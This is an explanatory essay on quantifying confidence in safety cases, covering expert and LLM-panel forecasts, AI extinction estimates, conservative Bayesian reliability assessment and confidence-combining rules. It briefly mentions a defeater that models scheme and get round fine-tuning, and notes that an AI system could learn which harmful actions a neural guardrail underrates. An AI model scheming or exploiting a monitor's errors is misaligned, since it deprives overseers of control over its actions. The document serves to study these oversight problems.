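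A more basic objection is that seed questions need known answers, so they tend to cover things that somebody has measured, whereas people consult experts about things that nobody has measured. Skill at guessing bursting pressures may not extend to guessing how operators behave in an emergency. This is the transport assumption again, and adding more seed questions of the same kind does not test it. The classical model seems good at exposing overconfident experts, but the case for its exact weights seems weaker. Much of the favourable evidence comes from the method's inventor and his co-authors.

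### A panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues tried to get probabilities for an AI safety case without human experts. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Their panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each prompted to play one of 40 roles, such as a macroeconomist or a policy analyst. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to the copies whose answers had changed least between rounds.

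To validate the panel, Barrett and colleagues gave it 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The questions all dated from after the model's training data ended and had since resolved. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those of the Metaculus forecasters and had a better calibration score. Barrett and colleagues note that the human forecasters had an advantage, because they could use news from months after the model's cutoff.

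The test is limited because cautious forecasts can be well calibrated and still have little resolution, like those of the imaginary forecaster who always says 66%. Tests on resolved questions are also error-prone, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, because information about the outcome can leak into the material a model sees.

Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters, specific doubts that would undermine the safety case if true. The panel gave 71% to the defeater that cyber risks may outpace monitoring, 67% to the one that developers lack incentives to shut a system down, and 19% to the one that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. The standard deviations were between four and seven points, which Barrett and colleagues present as a sign of consistency.

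But these doubts have no resolution date, and nobody has said what would settle them. The validation covered ordinary events with clear outcomes, so it cannot show how often doubts rated at 70% turn out to be justified. The small spread shows that copies of one model agree after reading each other's answers. If the model is biased, all 50 copies probably share the bias and will produce the same wrong number every time. The 95% intervals around the panel's Metaculus forecasts have a related weakness, because their width reflects Barrett and colleagues' choice to treat each forecast as though it rested on ten observations.

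Much stronger AI forecasters now exist, and some have records from live competitions. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that others came second and fifth. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing test called ForecastBench, could no longer statistically distinguish the best AI agents from skilled human forecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* cautions that the questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest time horizons. An AI's probability can now be a calibrated judgement for questions of that kind, but it would still be a stated one for the eight defeaters.

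### Why a good record says little about 1 in 1,000

If the engineer gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to each of 100 different failures and none happens, that is hardly evidence for her figure. Supporting it would take about 3,000 resolved cases without a failure, as it did for the alarm.

Her table for valves doesn't show whether her probabilities for rare events are reliable, because it covers only probabilities from 50% to 90%. Errors about rare events also barely change her overall Brier score. If she says 1 in 1,000 when the true probability is 1 in 100, the expected penalty is 0.00008, about a sixtieth of the calibration error she already has on valves. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) shows mathematically that forecasts of quantities can pass the standard tests of calibration and still be unreliable about extremes, so extremes need a separate test.

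*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) concludes that current scoring does not sufficiently penalise forecasters who ignore tail risks or greatly reward those who foresee them. It adds that a forecast of 3% may lead decision-makers to assume that the event won't happen.

### The dispute over AI extinction probabilities

The hardest case is the probability that AI will cause human extinction, which people in the field often quote as a percentage. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on these figures. They say that none of the three ways a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic works for extinction risk from AI.

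One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. Car insurers can do this because they have accident records for similar drivers, but nothing in the past resembles losing control of a superintelligent machine. Another way is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency. AI risk depends on technology and politics, for which no comparable theory exists. Forecasters must therefore rely on their own judgement, and their estimates vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

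Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from a thought experiment that a habit of overestimating tail risks cannot be detected empirically from a forecaster's record. Forecaster F always gives the true probability. Forecaster G does the same, but gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and F and G forecast different events. To be 95% sure that F scores better would take around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and around a trillion under the Brier score.

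That goes too far, because overall scores are poor at detecting this kind of miscalibration. In a calibration table, the events to which G gave 1% would happen about 0.5% of the time, and about 2,000 of them would usually be enough to reveal the difference. Since only one forecast in 100 falls into that group, this would take about 200,000 forecasts in total. If a forecaster gave 1% to events that happen once in a million, about 300 resolved cases would be strong evidence that the forecaster was miscalibrated. The stronger part of their argument is that no such set of comparable cases exists for extinction by AI.

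Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also encourages higher estimates, since a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think those who want to restrict people's freedom bear the burden of proof.

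Forecasters reply that calling a risk "negligible" is also a claim about probability, only a vaguer one. They add that governments have to form a view of nuclear escalation, even though it also has hardly any precedents. They also argue that a series of estimates can be informative even if no single one is reliable. For example, the probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, and the invasion began on 24 February. This example is limited because forecasters could watch troops gathering at the border and Metaculus has a record on questions about world events.

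Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. In another reply, a comment at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. The objection seems right. Their case against the percentages shows that the percentages are stated judgements, but it counts equally against a confident claim that the risk is small. Their preferred policies don't depend on that claim, because they should help whether the risk is high or low.

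More discussion has not made the estimates converge. The Forecasting Research Institute later asked 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI to examine each other's reasons. Afterwards, the concerned group gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%.

### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

Narayanan and Kapoor see more value in forecasting milestones, such as benchmark scores, because forecasters can build up a track record. Part of that record now exists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which scores the 38 questions that have resolved out of the 172 in the 2022 tournament. Four of the 38 concerned what AI would achieve on tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading.

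| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

It is hard to say how strongly this counts against the superforecasters. If the four outcomes had been independent, their figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But one fast trend in AI could produce all of them, and the chance could then be as high as 2.3%. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that some experts take this view and count the misses of recent years as one correlated failure. Others suspect that the superforecasters' usual method, which starts from historical rates and adjusts slightly, works badly for AI.

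Forecasts of AI progress have continued to miss. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how well AI would do on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked his own forecasts as well as other people's. He had expected 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 94% by September. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only a little. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment.

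Forecasters also overestimate some technologies. In the 2022 tournament they were far too optimistic about green hydrogen. The median forecasts for its 2024 cost were $4.50 per kilogram from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but not clearly more accurate than that rule.

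The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks. The data therefore do not support the conclusion that those who were right about AI progress are also right about AI risk. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

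## Combining uncertain beliefs with test results

An engineer can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much test results should change her beliefs about very rare failures, even though nobody can observe enough outcomes to check those beliefs.

Suppose an engineer thinks, before the gas alarm is tested, that it is equally likely to be a good alarm, which misses 1 leak in 1,000, or a poor one, which misses 1 in 100. A good alarm has a 74% chance of sounding in all 299 trials, and a poor one has a 5% chance. If the alarm sounds every time, she multiplies her odds by the ratio of those chances, about 15. Her even odds become 15 to 1, or a 94% belief that the alarm is good. Unlike the test team's confidence level, this 94% is a probability about this particular alarm, and it depends on her initial belief. If she had given the good alarm only a 10% chance, the same results would have raised her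 belief to 62%.

The calculation was easy because there were only two possible miss rates. A real alarm's probability of failure on demand (pfd) could be any number from 0 to 1, so an ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a prior distribution, which represents how strongly she believes in each possible value x before the tests. After n tests without failure, she multiplies the prior at each x by (1 − x)^n, the chance that a system with that pfd would pass them all, and then rescales the result so that it adds up to 1.

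### What a convenient prior adds

Hardly anyone has a considered opinion about every possible failure probability between 0 and 1, so analysts tend to pick a standard curve, often from the beta family, in which the prior at x is proportional to x^(r − 1)(1 − x)^(s − 1). These curves are convenient because n tests without a failure add n to s.

Setting r and s to 1 gives the uniform prior, under which all miss rates are equally likely. With this prior, 298 clean trials, one fewer than the test team needed, give a 95% belief that the miss rate is below 1%. The prior is less neutral than it looks, because someone who held it would have believed, before any test, that there was a 50% chance that the alarm missed more than half of all leaks.

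A more sensible curve doesn't remove the problem. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) compares three beta priors with the same expected pfd, 1 in 10,000. The last column below adds the effect of 10,000 failure-free tests.

| Beta prior (r, s) | Belief before tests that pfd ≤ 1 in 10,000 | Belief after 10,000 clean tests |
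|---|---|---|
| 2; 20,000 | 60% | 80% |
| 1; 10,000 | 63% | 86% |
| 0.1; 1,000 | 83% | 98% |

Three engineers who agreed on the average would end up with doubts of 20%, 14% and 2% because their prior curves had different shapes, which they may have chosen for convenience. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) object in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that such a curve often adds unjustified assumptions. These may do no harm when the data outweigh the prior, but with few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on them.

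### Reporting the worst result that the beliefs allow

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method, now known as conservative Bayesian inference, that avoids inventing details of the prior distribution. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the most pessimistic result.

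Suppose her only belief is that the pfd is at most ε, with probability θ. Usually ε is the developers' engineering goal, and θ is her confidence that they have achieved it. She wants to know how confident she can be, after n tests without failure, that the pfd is at most b, a less demanding target.

To find the worst prior, she has to place her belief where the clean record will help the claim least. The share θ must lie between 0 and ε, and it helps least at ε itself, where a clean record is least likely. The remaining 1 − θ lies above ε. Any of it between ε and b would support the claim, so the worst prior puts none there. It puts all of it just above b, because a system there is more likely to pass every test than any other unacceptable system. That leaves two possible values, and Bayes' theorem gives a worst-case belief of

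θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

With ε = 1 in 10,000, b = 1 in 1,000 and n = 1,000, (1 − ε)^n is 0.905 and (1 − b)^n is 0.368. For θ = 0.9, the result is 0.814/(0.814 + 0.037), or 96%.

| Belief before tests that pfd ≤ 1 in 10,000 (θ) | Worst-case belief that pfd ≤ 1 in 1,000 after 1,000 clean tests | After 3,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 99% | 830 |
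| 50% | 71% | 94% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 21% | 62% | 5,710 |

The zero-failure bound requires 2,995 tests for the same target, regardless of prior belief. In every row, 1,000 failure-free tests multiply the odds by the same factor, about 2.5. The first row reaches 96% mainly because the assessor was already 90% sure. A reader who disagrees with her can use a different θ in the formula.

Only the number of tests and the absence of failures come from observation. The assessor judges θ, while ε and b are targets that somebody chose. She must also judge whether the tests are independent and resemble real demands. The result is therefore a degree of belief, and calling it conservative doesn't make it safe to rely on if θ is too high. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe the conservatism as relative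 to the stated beliefs, the statistical model, the observations and the claim. They add that the worst prior does not represent the assessor's own beliefs. She need not believe that only two pfds are possible.

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. According to a classical analysis by the RAND Corporation, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, at 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also suggests that high initial confidence could make the testing feasible.

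Such confidence needs its own evidence, which might come from a simple backup system that can stop the car safely and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. But Zhao and colleagues consider justifying beliefs strong enough for the safety now wanted from these vehicles to be an unsolved problem.

The method cannot support a claim stricter than ε, however many tests the system passes. If the claimed bound b is below ε, the worst prior can put all of θ between b and ε, leaving no prior probability that the claim is true.

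A failure greatly increases the testing needed to support a claim, because even one is very unlikely in a nearly perfect system. The worst-case prior therefore puts θ at the lowest pfd that the assessor considers possible, which she must specify. If she allows zero, one failure reduces her confidence in the claim to zero. Zhao and colleagues set the floor at 10^-15 per mile, reasoning that a tyre or engine can always fail. With θ = 90% and one fatality, supporting a limit of about 4 fatalities per billion miles takes 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.2 billion under a uniform prior. Lowering the floor to 10^-16 would add more than 500 million miles, although no road test could distinguish the two floors.

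### When the tests may be correlated

All these figures assume independent tests. Salako and Zhao relax this assumption by letting the chance of a failure straight after another failure differ from the overall pfd. In the extreme case, every later test repeats the first result, so a system with a pfd of 1 in 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of a clean record, whether testers run ten tests or ten million. This case is artificial, but Salako and Zhao mention ordinary problems with a similar effect, such as test cases that are easier than real demands or people who overlook failures when judging the results.

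Suppose the assessor gives this kind of correlation a probability of φ, no larger than 1 − θ. In the worst case, it applies to a system just above b, which is then almost certain to pass. Her belief in the claim becomes

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)^n + φ(1 − b)].

With θ = 90%, φ = 5% and the same targets as before, this is 92% after 1,000 clean tests. It peaks just below 93% at about 2,200 tests, then falls to 87% after 10,000 and 11% after 50,000. Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall with their three beta priors. Negative correlation, in which failures and successes tend to alternate, made no noticeable difference.

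Good results weaken the claim here, although this seems perverse. A system with a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000 would be expected to fail about five times in 50,000 independent tests. If no failures are seen, the only explanation available in this worst case is that the tests are not revealing them.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show that the worst-case result no longer falls if the assessor gives some probability θ to the system being fault-free. She then has a better explanation for a record without failures, and the result rises towards a limit of θ/(θ + φ(1 − b)), which is 94.7% for the figures above. More tests of the same kind cannot raise this limit, because a fault-free system and tests that never reveal failures produce the same record. Planting known faults can help to distinguish the two. Salako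 and Zhao also find that a few failures can sometimes leave the assessor more confident than none would, because they show that the tests can reveal failures.

### The chance of failure at the next demand

A plant's owner may want to know how likely the system is to fail on the next demand, rather than whether its pfd is below a target. If she is unsure of the pfd, that probability is the average of the possible pfds, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is.

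Bishop and colleagues study an expert who makes a claim about a pfd but cannot be certain of it. Let the claim be that the pfd is at most y, and let x be her doubt about it. With probability 1 − x the claim is true, and at worst the pfd then equals y. With probability x it is false, and if she can say nothing about that case, the worst possibility is that the system always fails. The chance of failure at the next demand is therefore at most

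(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

When x and y are both small, this is almost exactly x + y, so a doubt of 1 in 1,000 adds as much as a pfd of 1 in 1,000.

According to Salako and Zhao's first paper, the software-based primary protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had a target pfd of 1 in 1,000. To leave a margin, assessors might claim a pfd of 1 in 10,000 for such a system. To guarantee that the chance of failure at the next demand is at most 1 in 1,000, they would need 99.91% confidence in that claim, because their doubt could be no more than 0.0009/0.9999. Even if they claimed that the system could never fail, they would still need 99.9% confidence. With 95% confidence in either claim, they could guarantee only that the chance of failure is at most about 5%. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argue for quantifying confidence in such claims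 as part of risk assessment.

The bound assumes that the system always fails if the claim is false, and a single success rules that out. A short period of failure-free operation therefore lowers the bound a great deal. With 90% confidence in a pfd of 1 in 10,000, the worst-case chance of failure starts at 10%. If demands are independent, it falls to about 1 in 2,000 after 100 clean demands and 1 in 7,200 after 1,000, and it approaches 1 in 10,000 in the long run. Strigini (2023) explained in a workshop talk that even if the system belongs to the unlucky 10%, a long safe record shows that it cannot be very bad. But the risk is highest at the start, so it matters whether the first 1,000 demands occur on a test rig or in a running plant.

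The starting confidence can come from an assurance case. Bloomfield and Rushby say that this confidence, combined with failure-free testing or early operation, can yield credible worst-case estimates of long-term reliability. For example, if the case gives 90% confidence that the system has no faults, then after 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is about 1 in 25,000, and it keeps falling with further failure-free demands.

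The worst prior depends on the question, so an assessor can't work out one and reuse it for every claim in a safety case. Suppose a system has handled 100 demands without a failure. If the question is whether it will fail on the next demand, the worst prior puts the 10% doubt at a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 1%. If the question is whether the pfd is below 0.1%, the worst prior puts the doubt just above 0.1%. Salako and Muhammad find the worst prior for the chance of surviving any number of future demands, given beliefs about any number of pfd ranges.

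### When the whole argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply similar reasoning to any calculated probability of a catastrophe. A calculation gives the chance of the catastrophe X on condition that the argument A behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

If a flaw in the argument made the catastrophe certain, this would reduce to x + y − xy. Usually the fallback risk, P(X | not A), is much lower than 1, since the conclusion of a flawed argument can still be true. Suppose the calculated risk is 10^-9, the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the fallback risk is 10^-3. The total is then about 10^-5, or ten thousand times the calculated risk. Lowering the calculated risk to 10^-12 would barely change the total.

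An error in a calculated risk of 10^-9 is more likely to have understated the risk than exaggerated it, because the true figure could be much higher but only very slightly lower. For a calculated risk of 30%, the two kinds of error could be equally likely.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations, and Ord and colleagues give examples of each. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because physicists did not yet know about radioactive heating. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

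The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States, shows why the fallback risk matters as much as the chance of a flaw. Its safety case included a calculation that the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw after the collider had run for five years. The safety case used the Earth's survival of natural particle collisions as evidence of safety, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they got a limit of 1 in a trillion per year, which is still below the original 2 in a billion.

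A second argument reduces the doubt if it doesn't share the first one's flaws. A safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments about microscopic black holes. The first was that any that formed would decay. The second was that even if some were stable, they couldn't shed their electric charge, which a dangerous one would have to do. The third was that if they could shed it, those able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million. But they all rely on current physics, so the real chance is probably higher.

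### Is the doubt only another guess?

The 1% doubt and the fallback risk of 10^-3 are themselves judgements, and the total depends heavily on them. With a fallback risk of 10^-6, it would be about 10^-8 instead of 10^-5. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what the fallback risk for the LHC is.

The chance of a flaw is easier to estimate, because there are records of past errors. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance of error in the LHC's safety assessment, citing research that found flawed statistics in about a tenth of articles in two leading journals. These figures differ by a factor of up to 100, and none comes from a set of safety arguments.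 Many of the statistical errors were slips in rounding or copying, which need not affect an article's conclusion.

Strigini proposes studying how often safety claims of a given kind have turned out to be false. In another talk, Strigini (2025) mentioned a future report on airworthiness directives, orders regulators issue when they find an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft already in service. Such a study could replace part of the guess with a measured rate, at least for aircraft.

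*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the objection differently, arguing that people must rely on rough expert estimates when they cannot avoid a choice and doing nothing is one of the options. This seems right, and leaving the doubt out would amount to guessing that it is zero. But the need to decide does not make the estimate more accurate, and a safety case should not present 10^-5 as a measurement.

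The formula may be more useful in reverse, starting from an acceptable level of risk. Ord and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. A disaster would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so the chance of a flaw multiplied by the fallback risk would have to be below 1.5 × 10^-7. Even if only 1 in 10,000 such arguments were flawed, the fallback risk would have to be below 0.15%. This calculation shows what the LHC's defenders still had to argue for, but it does not establish whether the LHC was safe.

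### A Bayesian bound on harm from an AI system

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a worst-case check on an AI system's actions. A separate program, the guardrail, holds a collection of theories about how the world works, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The guardrail updates each theory's probability by Bayes' theorem as data arrive. It blocks an action if any theory that is still plausible gives a probability of harm above a set threshold. Averaging the theories' estimates would be less cautious, because mistaken theories could outweigh the correct one.

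The guardrail ranks theories by their current probability and treats a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose the true theory started with prior probability w. The reciprocal of its current probability behaves like the stake in an anytime-valid test because its expected value never grows, so the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δw is at most δ. If α is less than δw, the true theory remains plausible as long as its probability is at least δw, because the combined probability of any group of theories is at most 1. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest probability of harm predicted by any plausible theory is never lower than the true probability, however long the system runs. This holds even if the data are not independent.

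The guarantee from Bengio and colleagues holds only if the true theory is in the collection and the designers set α using a value no higher than that theory's prior probability. This is hard to check because the designers don't know which theory is true. They also need a complete prior over theories. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids that requirement by taking the worst case over many priors, whereas Bengio and colleagues choose one prior and take the worst case over theories.

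Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. The rewards followed one of 1,024 possible rules, all equally likely at the start, and the machine exploded if a reward was too high. A guarantee with δ = 5% would require α below about 1 in 20,000, and there is no guarantee when α is above 1 in 1,024. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it blocked few actions and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averages the theories. A realistic collection would contain far more than 1,024 theories, so the true one might have a much smaller prior probability, and α would have to be smaller still.

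Excessive caution is one of six open problems that Bengio and colleagues list. Others include how to calculate the probabilities for a realistic collection of theories and how to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into something a program can assess. A practical guardrail would probably use a neural network to approximate the calculation, and the proof doesn't cover the network's errors. An AI system that keeps proposing actions could learn which harmful actions the network rates as less risky than they are, so those errors may not be random.

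## Confidence numbers in assurance cases

A safety case for a whole plant divides its top claim into smaller claims, divides those again, and rests the smallest ones on evidence such as test reports. An assessor who gives each of the smallest claims a probability then needs rules for calculating her confidence in the claims above them. For example, if she has 90%, 85% and 80% confidence in three subclaims, her confidence in the claim above could be anything from 55% to 99.7%, depending on how the three support it.

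### Probabilities inside and outside the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish internal from external probabilities. An internal probability is part of a claim in the case. For the gas alarm, the claim might be that the alarm misses fewer than 1% of leaks, and the 299 trials and some statistical theory would have to justify the 1%. An external probability is an assessor's confidence in that claim, perhaps 90% after she has considered how realistic the trials were.

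A developer can trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. Barrett and colleagues point out that the developer of an AI system could claim that it poses no cyber risk and accept low confidence in that claim, or could claim only that the chance of losses above a certain amount is below some limit, which is easier to be confident about. A confidence figure therefore means little without the exact wording of the claim. In the car and aircraft industries, developers can also justify a claim indirectly, by following a standard that sets how much assurance work each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues note that no such standard exists for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

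### From evidence to a claim

Most published rules for combining confidence concern external probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby's rules are part of the framework they introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). In this framework, reviewers first check that each claim follows logically from the claims below it. They also search for defeaters and must resolve each one or accept it as a residual doubt too small to matter. They assign probabilities only after completing these steps.

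Evidence enters the argument first as a measured claim, which states what the evidence is (for example, that the alarm sounded in all 299 trials), and then as a useful claim, which states what it means (that the alarm reliably detects leaks at the plant). The assessor estimates the probability of the useful claim given the measured one. The inference from one to the other may also depend on a condition, called a sideclaim. For the alarm, the sideclaim would be the transport assumption that staged releases resemble real leaks.

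The assessor multiplies the result by her confidence in the sideclaim. Suppose she has 80% confidence in a subclaim and 90% in the sideclaim, and judges that the inference preserves 95% of her confidence. Her confidence in the parent claim is then 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 68%.

### Rules for combining subclaims

When a claim has several subclaims, the rule for combining confidence in them depends first on whether they must all be true. If they must, and they are independent, the assessor multiplies her confidence in each. For example, if she has 95% confidence in one subclaim and 90% in another, her confidence that both are true is 85.5%.

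If she doesn't know whether the subclaims are independent, she can add up her doubts instead, where doubt is 100% minus confidence. Doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so her confidence that both subclaims are true should be at least 85%. It also cannot exceed 90%, her confidence in the weaker subclaim. These limits, called Fréchet bounds, are the lowest and highest probabilities a combination can have when nobody knows how its parts depend on one another.

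Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to part of a safety case for an AI system. The claim was that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the system offline within seven days. The developer would have to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within the next five, and switch the system off within one more. The illustrative confidences in these steps were 48%, 81% and 56%, and their product is 22%. The doubts add up to more than 100%, so the other rule gives no guarantee. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the product is exact here, even though the steps are not independent, because the confidence in each later step is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

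Other subclaims support the same claim in different ways. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, leftover code that should never run. Testing gives 95% confidence, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the two methods miss things independently, static analysis removes 90% of the doubt that testing leaves. The remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%. This rule is called the product of doubts.

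The independence of the two methods is a sideclaim. If the assessor is only 90% sure of it, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 89.5%. They conclude that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low. But the result is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so on this calculation the assessor would do better to leave out the static analysis.

That cannot be right if only independence is in doubt, because testing would still give 95% confidence even if the methods overlapped completely. Weighting the two cases gives 90% × 99.5% + 10% × 95%, or about 99%. Multiplying by the confidence in the sideclaim makes sense when both methods would be worthless if the sideclaim were false, for example if it says that both teams examined the program that will run.

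The product of doubts can also count the same belief twice. Suppose that before seeing any evidence, the assessor was 80% sure the program had no unreachable code, and that both her 95% and her 90% include this belief. By Bayes' theorem, two independent pieces of evidence should raise her confidence to 97.7%, which leaves more than four times as much doubt as the 99.5% the rule gives.

If she knows nothing about how the methods overlap, she can again use Fréchet bounds. Two methods that each give 49% confidence could together give as little as 49% if they remove the same doubts, or as much as 98% if they remove entirely different ones. The product of doubts gives 74%.

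A weighted sum is meant for subclaims that each cover a separate share of the risk. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from everything else, including both at once. If confidence in how the system handles these three cases is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively, the weighted sum is 90.5%. Including 99% confidence in a sideclaim that the list is complete reduces this to 89.6%.

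The table applies the rules to three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| Rule | When it applies | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All must be true, dependence unknown | at least 55% |
| Product | All must be true, independent | 61% |
| Chain | Each builds on the one before (90%, then 89%, then 95%) | 76% |
| Weighted sum | Each covers a separate share of the risk (50%, 30%, 20%) | 86.5% |
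| Highest single figure | Each supports the whole claim, dependence unknown | at least 90% |
| Product of doubts | Each supports the whole claim, independent | 99.7% |

For more complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which, with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. Their example is a program tested with an oracle, a procedure that decides whether each output is correct. Engineers derive the oracle and the program from the same specification, so an error in the specification can affect both. The example shows that final confidence can be high even when the tests are weak. A faulty program passes its tests 33% of the time, yet an assessor can be 99.5% sure that a program that has passed is correct, mainly because her other assumptions made her 98.5% sure before the tests.

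Bloomfield and Rushby say that the inputs were "plucked from the air" and that such a model is useful mostly for seeing what depends on what. Its results are also hard to check by eye. The printed input tables imply that a faulty program passes about 14% of the time, not 33%, so either the tables or the results contain an error. A reader who looked only at the final confidence would hardly notice the error, because correcting it moves that figure from 99.5% to 99.8%.

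### Why long arguments score badly

The argument about taking an AI system offline has seven components that each need a probability: three pieces of evidence, a sideclaim for each, and a sideclaim for the step that joins them. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 95% confidence overall would require about 99.3% confidence in each component, if all seven are equal, whether one multiplies confidences or adds doubts. They expect such confidence to be extremely hard to achieve, especially for judgements about future events. The seven components are also only a small part of a full safety case. With 100 components at 99.3% each, the product would be about 50%.

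Few assessors could show that their 99.3% is a calibrated judgement, because that would take more than 400 comparable judgements without an error.

Both rules also penalise thoroughness, because every additional claim that is in any doubt lowers the total. A careful case that states its assumptions can therefore score worse than a careless one that omits them. Bloomfield and Rushby once suggested raising the result by hand to compensate. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to reproduce or compare.

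Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the two rules for general use, because the rules give low figures whatever the argument's structure. But a low figure is no reason to change the rule. If all seven components must be true, and the doubts about them are independent, the product is the correct figure. A rule that gives higher figures is justified only if the argument has a different structure, for instance if several methods support the same claim.

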